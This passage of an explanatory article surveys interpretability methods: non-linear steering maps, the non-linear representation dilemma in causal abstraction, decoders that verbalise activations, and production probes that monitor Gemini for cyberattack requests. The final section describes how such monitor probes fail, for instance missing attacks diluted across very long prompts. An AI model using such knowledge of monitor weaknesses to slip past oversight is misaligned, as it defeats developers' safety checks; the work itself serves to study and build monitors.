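2. The researcher adds α to the first coordinate and leaves the others alone. (The vector e₁ has a 1 in first place and zeros elsewhere.)
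3. The inverse function f⁻¹ converts the result back into an activation, and the model's later layers run as usual.

If *f* only rotates the activation, this is ordinary steering. For weekdays on a circle, *f* could instead convert each point's two coordinates into an angle and a distance from the centre. Adding a seventh of a turn to the angle would then move every day to the next one, which no fixed steering vector can do. Kim's claim that linear interventions can't handle such circles is true only of edits along a fixed direction, not of replacing both coordinates, as Engels and colleagues did.

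For a real model, nobody knows *f* in advance, so Kim trains an invertible neural network to serve as *f* while keeping the language model frozen. The researcher has to supply inputs with and without the feature and choose where in the model to intervene. For each pair of inputs, the procedure applies *f* to both activations, copies the first coordinate from the input with the feature to the one without it, and converts the result back with the inverse of *f*. Training adjusts *f* until these swaps make the model behave as if the feature were present.

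This requires a measure of success. If the feature makes particular tokens more likely, the procedure can reward those tokens. Otherwise, it finds places in later activations where a difference of means separates the two sets of inputs well, and rewards edits that move the activations there towards the average for inputs with the feature. After training, the researcher no longer needs pairs and can set the coordinate to its average value on inputs with the feature.

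Kim reports that this worked about as well as strong linear methods while changing the activations far less, and concludes that *f* had found a non-linear feature inside the model. However, *f* is trained only to make the edit work, and a flexible enough *f* might do that without matching anything the model computes. In Kim's tests the method worked best in the middle layers and poorly in early ones. This is some evidence against that possibility, because a map that could force any result should work in every layer. A tougher check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network.

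### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues ran that check while studying causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. In one of their tasks, a network receives four items and must decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. A natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and then compares them.

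To test whether the network follows this algorithm, a researcher swaps one variable between two inputs. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm answers "no". Replacing the first variable with its value from an input whose first pair doesn't match changes the answer to "yes". The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network, using an invertible map like Kim's to decide which coordinates stand for the variable. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

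Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect match exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
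- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions help explain the result. Because the activation identifies the input, the map can itself compute whether the first pair matches and write the answer into a coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map can return an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The map has then run the algorithm, and the network may never have computed the variable.

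Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem, and that the last assumption isn't always needed. With untrained networks, complex maps scored over 80% on the matching task, where guessing would give about 50%. For language models, they used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched it perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million weights.

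An unrestricted map finds variables whether or not the network uses them. Requiring the map to be linear avoids these trivial matches but can miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly.

One response to the limits of linear methods is to accept them. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard write that nobody has yet found a non-linearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model. They count circular representations as linear features with several dimensions. Linear methods may therefore miss little in practice, but most searches have used linear maps, which would have missed such a variable.

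Researchers can also report how complex a map must be to match the algorithm. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map matched it almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Simpler maps succeeded only later, and a linear map came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This pattern seems to favour a linear encoding, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task.

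The most convincing reply is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training data. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The eight-layer maps did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the test sentences contained only new names. Geiger, Harding and Icard base their response on this kind of test. They accept that a network may trivially implement almost any algorithm, but they want an explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, if a child compares shapes and faces by checking each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work for arrows. They cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

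Passing such a test still wouldn't show which part of the network represents the variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this can remain unknown even when an algorithm and a network agree under every corresponding intervention.

### Decoders that answer in words

Some recent decoders are language models. A researcher inserts an activation from the model under study into a second model, often a copy of the first, and asks it a question such as "What is the name of the city?" Some methods use the second model as it is, while others train it on questions about activations. The decoder can answer in free text, so the researcher doesn't have to choose labels in advance. But it can also use information from its own training, which makes it hard to tell whether an answer came from the activation or from the decoder.

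*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions from earlier studies, such as naming a country's currency. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a trained decoder was right 64% of the time on average. The ordinary model, given only the text, also scored 64%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well overall as decoding the activations directly, so a decoder could succeed on these questions by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

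To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with home countries, favourite foods and other attributes, and taught these facts only to the model under study. In one version the attributes suited the names, in another they were shuffled among the people, and in a third both names and attributes were fictional. The table shows how often each method named the right country.

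| Facts the studied model had learned | Trained decoder with activations | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled attributes | 3% | 2% |
| Fictional attributes | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did well only when a name was a good clue to the country. With activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, it gave the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones, so it was mostly guessing from the names. In a reversed test, the decoder knew about the invented people and the studied model didn't. It still gave right answers, 12% of the time for countries and 45% for foods, which can't have come from the other model's knowledge. (Some may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.)

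The zeros in the table are weaker evidence against the decoder than they seem, because the activations may have contained little of the information. On a larger set of fictional people, linear probes trained directly on the activations were only 18% to 38% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing among ten values. A fairer test of the decoder would use facts that a simpler probe can read reliably.

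Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, try to make it harder for the decoder to answer from the text alone. They split a model's written reasoning in two and train the decoder to answer questions about the second part using activations from the first. Another model writes the questions so that the answers can't be inferred from the first part's text but might be from its activations. This training improved the decoder more than any other change they made, and its answers became more specific.

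The decoder still often gives made-up answers. One remedy is to repeat each question and keep only the answers that recur. On a task where the studied model has a secret word, the decoder was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers given in at least eight of ten attempts, 94.3% were right, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer came from the activation, since a decoder could produce the same guess ten times, although a secret word is hard to guess correctly.

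These decoders are most useful for open questions that no fixed set of labels covers. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, an earlier decoder scored 2.10 out of 5 using activations from the last 50 tokens, better than the model itself scored when given the full text and the same question. The advantage disappears on narrow questions, where further training on specific tasks never made the decoder outperform a simple linear probe. In an informal check in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a decoder detected two of three factual errors in a model's description of a film, but asking the model about its own statements worked about as well.

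### Probes for deployed models

Developers who use probes to monitor a model have less reason to worry about whether the probe, rather than the model, does the computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They judged the probes by missed attacks, false alarms, cost and performance on new kinds of data. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

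A prompt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a probe has to combine many activations into one score. The simplest linear version averages w · h over all tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily:

score = Σ aⱼ (v · yⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yₖ)

Here yⱼ is the output of a small neural network applied to the activation at token *j*. The vector *q* determines how much each token counts, and *v* determines what it contributes. The full probe sums several such scores. Another version calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

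| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention, all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

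The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe, trained the same way, and differ only in how they combine the scores for individual tokens. Suppose 50 tokens of an attack score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is +4.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but almost exactly −1 in one of 900,000. The probe then misses the attack in the longer prompt, although the activations at those 50 tokens may be just as easy to read as in the shorter one. The 99.1% is therefore a result of averaging and is little evidence of how the model represents attacks.

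The overall error also reflects the developers' priorities, since it weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to test about 2,500 probe designs against a similar measure, and the best design it found matched their best handmade probe. This is a sensible way to build a monitor, but there is no reason to expect the winning design to resemble anything the model does. A probe also costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of prompts where the probe's classification was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

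Non-linear probes had a smaller advantage on 12 public datasets, where the training and test texts were similar. With activations from Gemma-2 9B, the best non-linear designs had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for an earlier study's linear classifier. Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe reached only 0.814, probably because they had tuned their training settings for much larger probes. A researcher who compared only the probes trained with those settings could easily have mistaken poor training for evidence of a non-linear encoding.
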